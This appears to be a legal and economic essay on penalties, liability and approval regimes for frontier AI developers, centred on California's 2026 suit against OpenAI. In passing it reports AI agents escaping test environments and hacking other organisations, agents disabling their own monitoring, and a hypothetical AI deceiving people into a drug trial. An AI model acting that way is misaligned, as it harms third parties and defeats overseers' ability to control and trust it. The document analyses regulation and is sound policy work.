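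A public nuisance is something that harms or endangers a whole community or a considerable number of people, such as a factory that fouls a town's air. California argues that OpenAI's unsafe testing endangers anyone who depends on an internet-connected computer, and that this danger outweighs the social value of such testing. The California Attorney General's Office's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), adds that the public shouldn't have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments.

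Courts have disagreed about how far nuisance law applies. In 2017 a California appeal court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes, but in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court rejected a nuisance claim against a maker of opioid painkillers. OpenAI was running the models itself, so the common objection that a manufacturer no longer controls a product it has sold is weak here.

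### What the state wants and how OpenAI replied

California wants the court to order OpenAI to have monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The state also wants the company to return money or property it obtained through unfair competition and to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Those profits would be hard to calculate, because someone would have to decide how much of a later model's earnings resulted from unsafe testing.

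The state is asking for a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of the 80 losses of control counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court counted every misleading statement that reached a customer. California courts counted individual pieces of marketing in a case about pelvic mesh implants, and Johnson & Johnson's penalty came to about $302 million. In the earlier two-developer example, a developer gained $200 million by being the only one to skip tests. To reach that amount in penalties, the state would have to prove 40,000 violations by each defendant.

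OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He told the Associated Press that since July the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)).

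Other developers have had similar incidents, including Anthropic, whose models also broke into other organisations during tests. This raises a question of fairness, but it doesn't show that OpenAI took enough care. Bonta said in September that his team was "looking very closely" at both companies, according to *Rob Bonta* (Cheng, 2026), so OpenAI may not remain the only defendant. OpenAI's new safeguards are more relevant to the case, because the company could argue that they leave a judge little to order, though it would have to show that they work.

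The suit could discourage developers from recording and disclosing incidents, because much of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI itself. That evidence includes the count of more than 80 incidents and a published report that agents working inside the company had disabled monitoring. But the state also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about, and Bonta's office has publicly asked anyone with information to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Courts could encourage disclosure by reducing the penalty for a developer that reports an incident fully and promptly.

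Safety tests themselves could also come to look like misconduct. The complaint objects that OpenAI removes safeguards while experimenting with its models, but developers often have to remove them to find out what a model can do, as Anthropic did in its bioweapons trial. A court order would do more good if it focused on how OpenAI contains and monitors its models during tests. If removing safeguards became legally risky in itself, developers would have a reason to run weaker tests.

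### Why the state used general law

The title page of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance, but not SB 53. The state could still use a breach of SB 53 to support its case, because the Unfair Competition Law lets it treat a violation of another statute as an unlawful business practice. Several features of SB 53 probably made it a poor basis for the whole case.

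The law has no general rule that developers must test safely. The state has taken the view that the incident fell below the reporting threshold, and would have to abandon that view to penalise OpenAI under this law for failing to report it. Under the same law, the state could penalise a broken promise only if the promise was in OpenAI's published framework, which deals with catastrophic risks. OpenAI's broader assurances about secure testing also appeared elsewhere, and the Unfair Competition Law covers any business statement likely to deceive the public.

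The remedies also differ. SB 53 lets the attorney general seek a civil penalty, while the general laws let a judge order a company to change how it works. That order could matter much more than the fine to a company that will run thousands more tests. But by using the general laws, the state gives up the chance of a larger fine, since it is now seeking $2,500 and SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation.

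General law is also less predictable. A developer can't look up how secure a test environment must be to avoid being a public nuisance, and it may not find out until a judge decides years later. A specific statute would give clearer warning, so this case is a better argument for writing one than for relying on nuisance law.

### Other suits and investigations

Private groups have also gone to court. In September 2026 a public-interest law non-profit sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, arguing that the company had "straightforwardly violated California law" by failing to rein in agents it knew were out of control (Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). On 12 November a coalition of online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development (LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). If that suit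 succeeded, it would go far beyond any penalty for skipping tests, because it would stop careful developers too.

Florida is suing OpenAI over a product already on sale. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026), filed in Highlands County on 1 June, names five OpenAI companies and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally. It accuses OpenAI of building a chatbot it knew was unsafe and marketing it as reliable and suitable for children. Florida wants an injunction, damages, the surrender of profits and up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. The Associated Press reported that by mid-November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it.

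New York's new AI office can't enforce the RAISE Act until it takes effect in January 2027. The European Commission can already fine developers, but its requests for information come at an early stage and don't mean it has found a breach.

| Case | Main complaint |
|---|---|
| Midas Project's allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex | Missing safeguards and a broken safety plan |
| Non-profit's suit against OpenAI | Unsafe testing |
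| California's suit against OpenAI | Unsafe testing and misleading statements |
| Florida's suit against OpenAI and Altman | Unsafe product and misleading marketing |
| Advocacy groups' suit against five developers | Danger from further development |

None of these cases is mainly about a developer that skipped a pre-deployment test. The Midas Project's allegation comes closest, because it concerns a safety step that OpenAI allegedly promised to take before release. California's suit concerns a company that tested its models but, according to the state, did so dangerously.

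No court had ruled on California's claims when IBTimes UK reported on the suit, and as of early December 2026 no penalty was publicly known to have resulted from any of these cases. The lack of penalties doesn't show that developers are running all the tests they should. Most of these cases began with something the public could already see, so a developer that quietly skipped a test would probably not appear in the table.

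## Whether damages for harm could replace penalties

A skipped safety test can stay secret for years, but someone who finds their bank account empty knows that something has gone wrong. A legislature could therefore stop looking for skipped tests, leave testing to developers, and make them pay for any harm that follows.

A developer that expected to pay for all the harm its models caused would have good reason to run worthwhile tests. It would spend $5 million on a test that prevented $20 million of expected harm, but not on one that prevented $1 million. A statute might require both tests or neither. In 2024 Anthropic told Californian lawmakers that it preferred holding companies responsible for actual catastrophes to enforcing rules before any harm, as the law professor Gabriel Weil recounts in *Your AI Breaks It?*

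Courts can also judge each developer's precautions on the facts of the case, without waiting for a regulator to update its rules. An industry may find it harder to influence courts in many states than a single agency. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) makes these arguments, but argues that damages should supplement regulation and can't replace it.

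### Four factors

Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) identifies four factors that help decide between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm in full, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

One argument for damages is that they leave the choice of tests to the developer, which knows its model, training data and customers far better than any official does. But a government may know more about what stops people from building biological weapons. And if nobody has tested a model, its developer may not know much about the danger either.

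When the possible harm is very large, developers' limited ability to pay is a reason to prefer regulation to damages. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. Anthropic's market value of about $1.3 trillion is roughly ten times the hurricane damage but less than a tenth of the pandemic's cost. The company's shares would also lose much of their value after a disaster, when victims would need the money.

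A developer could escape being sued. Someone whose bank account is emptied may never learn that an AI model helped a thief steal her password. If she does, she still has to show which model it was and whether the fault lies with its developer, a company that modified it, or the thief. Some harms, such as interference in an election, leave no individual with an injury to sue over. Lawsuits can also take years, and most end in settlements that set no precedent for other developers.

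Damages are usually cheaper to administer than penalties, because courts only have to act after an accident, while inspectors have to check careful companies too. This advantage is small for frontier AI. There are few developers to inspect, and the Institute for Progress estimates that a government testing body would cost up to $84 million, far less than the harm at stake. A lawsuit with thousands of victims and rival technical experts would also be expensive.

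Developers can remain in a prisoner's dilemma despite the threat of damages if they escape some lawsuits or can't pay in full. In the earlier two-developer example, skipping tests gained a developer $200 million if its rival tested and $300 million if its rival skipped. Suppose skipping raises the chance of a disaster by one percentage point. If victims always won and collected in full, the added expected damages would exceed even the larger gain for any disaster costing more than $30 billion. If victims won half the time, the disaster would have to cost more than $60 billion. But if they won half the time and the company could pay only $20 billion, skipping would add at most $100 million to its expected damages, however large the disaster. That is less than either gain, so both developers would still skip.

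In a 1983 working-paper version of the article, Shavell concluded that liability should be the main control on the activities behind typical torts, while the law should directly constrain major hazards to health and the environment. His companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), finds that neither system is necessarily better and that using both is generally best, because regulators lack perfect information and injurers may not be sued or be able to pay. All of these problems apply to frontier AI, so the comparison supports combining liability with regulation and relying more on regulation for the largest risks.

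### Negligence and the missing test

Under American negligence law, a developer must pay damages if its failure to take reasonable care caused the victim's injury. If the developer broke a statute meant to prevent that kind of injury, courts often treat the breach as strong or even conclusive evidence of carelessness.

Suppose the law requires a cyberattack test, a developer skips it, and a criminal then uses the model to shut down a port. The port's operator can use the skipped test as evidence of negligence. This may be possible even under a law like California's, which gives victims no right to sue over the breach itself. If the developer had skipped only a biological test, the breach would be much weaker evidence, because the law required that test to prevent a different kind of harm.

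The port's operator must also show that the developer's carelessness caused the damage. The developer can argue that the test would have found nothing, or that the criminal would have used another company's model. A state seeking a civil penalty for the skipped test wouldn't have to rebut either argument.

Where no statute requires a test, industry practice can help a victim prove negligence. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that if most developers run a certain test, courts will usually treat failure to run it as strong evidence of negligence. This is less useful in a prisoner's dilemma, because if every developer skips the test, the victim has no better practice to point to. A court could still find the whole industry careless, but that case would be harder to win.

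It is also uncertain whether developers would have to pay for harm that criminals cause with their AI. A developer may escape liability if it couldn't have foreseen the misuse, though AI companies have warned about misuse so often that many would struggle to claim this. Some courts have protected gun makers from paying even for foreseeable crimes committed with their guns, and states could disagree about AI in the same way.

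### Weil's case for strict liability

Weil thinks courts consider too little when they decide whether someone was negligent. If a driver hits someone, a court asks whether he was speeding or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car. Similarly, a court is unlikely to ask whether a developer should have released its model at all. If the developer runs all the standard tests and someone still uses the model for a huge fraud, the developer will probably owe nothing, even if its engineers doubted that the safeguards would hold.

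Weil would therefore apply strict liability in tort, so that even a careful developer would have to pay for harm it caused. Courts already apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting or keeping a tiger. To decide whether an activity qualifies, they consider how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, how valuable the activity is, and how common it is in the community.

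People who carry out abnormally dangerous activities must pay for the harm they cause, even if they were careful. Developing frontier AI could qualify, since few companies do it and careful developers can't yet make it safe. But courts rarely add to the list of these activities, and they usually don't apply the rule to a manufacturer once it has sold a dangerous object. The rule therefore fits a model that escapes from the developer's own computers better than one that a customer misuses.

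Strict liability still can't make a company pay more than it has, so Weil adds punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss. He would impose them after a "near miss", a small accident that could easily have been much worse. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. The system has shown that it will deceive people to reach its goal, and a more capable one might have hidden this until it could do far more damage.

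Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, and no company could pay more than $100 billion. If there were 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, courts could cover the whole risk by adding $10 billion to the damages for each near miss. If there were only ten, they would have to add $1 trillion, which no developer could pay. Weil accepts that his scheme would do little to prevent the worst disasters if near misses turned out to be rare, and says lawmakers might then need an approval system like the one for medicines.

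The break-in at Hugging Face looks like a near miss, but a judge would have to estimate how likely a similar escape was to cause a catastrophe, and experts' estimates might differ by a factor of a thousand. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. If a near miss did $10 million of damage, punitive damages of $10 billion would be a thousand times the compensation.

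Weil also concedes that liability is a poor way to get developers to produce safety research that benefits everyone. A developer that pays only for its own accidents has little reason to share a test that would prevent a rival's accidents.

### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of negligence, partly because negligence takes more account of the benefits a developer brings to other people. Suppose a model is worth $10 billion to society, of which its developer earns $2 billion, and will cause $3 billion of harm despite every reasonable precaution. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $1 billion by releasing the model, even though its release would leave society $7 billion better off.

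In response to worries about innovation, Weil argues that if the benefits of AI outweigh the risks, developers and their customers should be willing to pay for the harm. This argument works if customers receive most of the benefit, but not if much of it goes to people who pay nothing, such as other scientists who build on a discovery. It also matters who bears the harm, because the $7 billion gain would be little comfort to victims who received no compensation.

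Ramakrishnan proposes two changes to negligence law. The first would let people sue over economic or emotional injuries when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. The second would apply when a model does something close to a crime, or clearly fails to perform as safely as people may legitimately expect. It would let the victim reach a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. A company whose systems a model had hacked could then go to trial even if the developer held all the test records.

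However, Ramakrishnan expects the threat of liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. A victim could use a worrying test result against the developer, as a prosecutor could. Even under strict liability, where the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness, the result could help trace the harm to the model. Ramakrishnan calls liability alone "in certain respects perverse" because society relies on developers to find these dangers. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to make sure developers investigate and reduce the risks properly.

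### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman proposes making the other frontier developers cover any damages that the developer responsible for a harm can't pay. He models this "shared residual liability" on the funds through which American insurance companies cover the debts of a failed insurer. Each developer's share would depend on its estimated risk, based on measures such as computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

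Suppose company A has a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster and could pay $40 billion. Its rivals, B and C, would have to pay the other $60 billion. B is twice as risky as C under the formula, so B would owe $40 billion and C $20 billion. A test would cost A $300 million, including the cost of the delay, and halve the chance of the disaster.

| If A runs the test | A saves | B saves | C saves |
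|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | $200 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| Shared residual liability | $200 million | $200 million | $100 million |

Under either system, A would lose $100 million by testing. But with shared liability, B would have a reason to find out whether A plans to test, and would gain by paying A slightly more than $100 million to test. B would also have a reason to give A any test or safeguard that made A's model safer. A safeguard that reduced the chance of A's disaster by a tenth of a percentage point would save B $40 million.

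Rivals may also insist on audits or common safety standards. In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman compares their possible insurance arrangements to those of large American law firms, which compete for clients but insure one another. If AI companies charged one another according to risk, a company that skipped tests would pay more even in years without an accident.

But watching A benefits both B and C, so each can free-ride on the other. C saves $100 million if B pays A to test. If the test cost $450 million, A would need $250 million from its rivals. That is more than either would pay alone, and each would want the other to pay as much as possible.

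Sharing costs could also make A more careless. Friedman's main answer is that A's rivals should start paying only when A has nothing left, so A's own loss stays at $40 billion. If they started after A had paid $10 billion, testing would save A only $50 million. He sees reasons for them to start earlier in some cases, such as when a bankrupt developer's staff and technology might go to a less careful company, and suggests that they could then lend A the money instead of giving it.

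The scheme could fail if the companies colluded. Companies that meet to discuss one another's tests could also agree to delay releases, raise prices or keep out newcomers. Friedman suggests exempting their safety agreements from competition law, which would make such deals harder to prevent unless the exemption was narrow. After a disaster, B and C would also stand to lose $60 billion if A were held responsible, so they would have a strong reason to help A hide evidence or argue that its model wasn't to blame.

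It could also punish careful companies, since C would owe $20 billion for A's disaster even if C had run every test. Friedman expects the formula to reward safer companies, but the measures he suggests reflect a company's size more than its care. A large developer that tested thoroughly could pay more than a small one that skipped its tests. Including audit results in the formula would help, but someone would then have to judge whether each company's tests were good enough, which is much of the work Friedman hopes to shift away from regulators.

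### Testing, liability and approval

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, compares damages with compulsory testing in a mathematical model. A single developer has designed an AI system and can either sell it to everyone at once or first release it to a limited group as a "beta test". A larger group makes useful information more likely but exposes more people to harm. After the test, the developer can withdraw the system. The developer is at least as optimistic about the harm as the regulator, who can't observe the developer's beliefs.

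In a simplified example of the model, the system is worth $100 to each user, and the developer charges that much. There is an 87% chance that the system is harmless and a 13% chance that it is harmful, in which case each user's licence causes $1,000 of harm to the public. The average harm is $130 per user, so selling to everyone immediately would do more harm than good. But because the system is probably harmless, a small trial may be worth its risks if it leads to a safe release later.

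Compulsory testing isn't enough to keep harmful systems off the market, because the harm falls on people other than the developer. If a test reveals $1,000 of harm per user, the developer can still earn $100 per user by selling the system.

Damages solve the problem if the developer shares the regulator's beliefs and can pay in full. It then expects to owe $130 for every $100 it earns, so it starts with a trial and withdraws the system if the result is bad. But if it thinks the chance of harm is only 6%, it expects to owe $60 and sells to everyone at once. If it agrees that the chance is 13% but can't pay more than its revenue, it expects to owe $13 for every $100 it earns and also sells to everyone at once.

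Charging the developer in advance for the expected harm doesn't solve the problem either. To set the right charge, the regulator would have to know what the developer believed, and the developer could pay less by pretending to be more worried than it was.

In the newest version of the model, compulsory testing combined with approval produces the best outcome. The regulator limits the number of people in the trial, reviews the results, and then permits or forbids wider release, without needing to know how optimistic the developer is. Guerreiro and colleagues also show that a tax could achieve the same outcome if it worked much like a very large penalty, taking all the revenue from any developer that departed from the best level of release.

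The working paper's first version, from 2023 and revised in 2024, concluded instead that testing combined with liability comes close to the best outcome when testing is cheap, even if developers can't pay for all the harm. This can work in the example because, once a trial has revealed the $1,000 harm, a developer that released the system would have to pay its entire $100 per user in damages and would gain nothing.

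That argument works best if the trial reveals the harm completely, as the earlier version assumes. In the newest version, some uncertainty remains after the trial, so an optimistic developer may still want to release the system despite a worrying result. In the earlier version, the developer also chooses how novel its system will be, and approval alone is inadequate because developers would still build systems that were too risky. The newest version starts with a finished system, so its support for approval may depend partly on leaving out that choice.

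Neither version includes rival developers, so the model can't show whether approval or liability would end a race between them. The newest version also measures success by the regulator's beliefs, so it overstates the benefits of approval if those beliefs are wrong. The model assumes that harm grows with the number of users, which makes a small trial fairly safe. That may be true of a system that spreads false information, but a single user could cause a disaster with a biological weapon. Developers need to test for such dangers before anyone outside the company has access.

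### Which failures need a penalty

Damages work best when the developer can afford to compensate the victim and the victim can trace the harm to the developer. If an AI system loses a business's records, the business can sue, and the developer has a reason to test more carefully next time. Damages are much weaker when the developer has done something dangerous but nobody has been hurt yet, or when the developer might not survive to pay.

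| Failure | Can damages correct it? | Is a penalty needed before harm? |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty model causes a customer an affordable loss | Usually | No |
| A model escapes during testing and damages another company | Partly, since the loss may be much smaller than the danger | Yes, for careless containment |
| A developer skips a required test, but no harm follows | No | Yes |
| A developer hides a dangerous result | Only if a victim can later trace the harm | Yes |
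| A release risks more harm than the developer could pay for | Only weakly | Yes, or a requirement for approval |
| A developer uses others' evaluations but shares none | No | Only if the law requires sharing |

A legislature that adopts both systems must decide whether obeying the testing law protects a developer from being sued. Unless a statute says otherwise, courts usually treat obeying safety regulations as necessary but not always sufficient to avoid liability. Complete protection would make the developer's costs more predictable, but it would remove the incentive to run useful tests that the law doesn't mention. A victim should therefore still be able to show that a reasonable developer would have done more.

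Keeping damages also reduces the penalty the state needs to impose. In the example where a developer could pay only $20 billion, skipping tests added $100 million to its expected damages, so the expected penalty would have to exceed $200 million, instead of $300 million, to make testing the better choice whatever the rival did. If only one offender in four paid the fine, the necessary fine would fall from $1.2 billion to $800 million.
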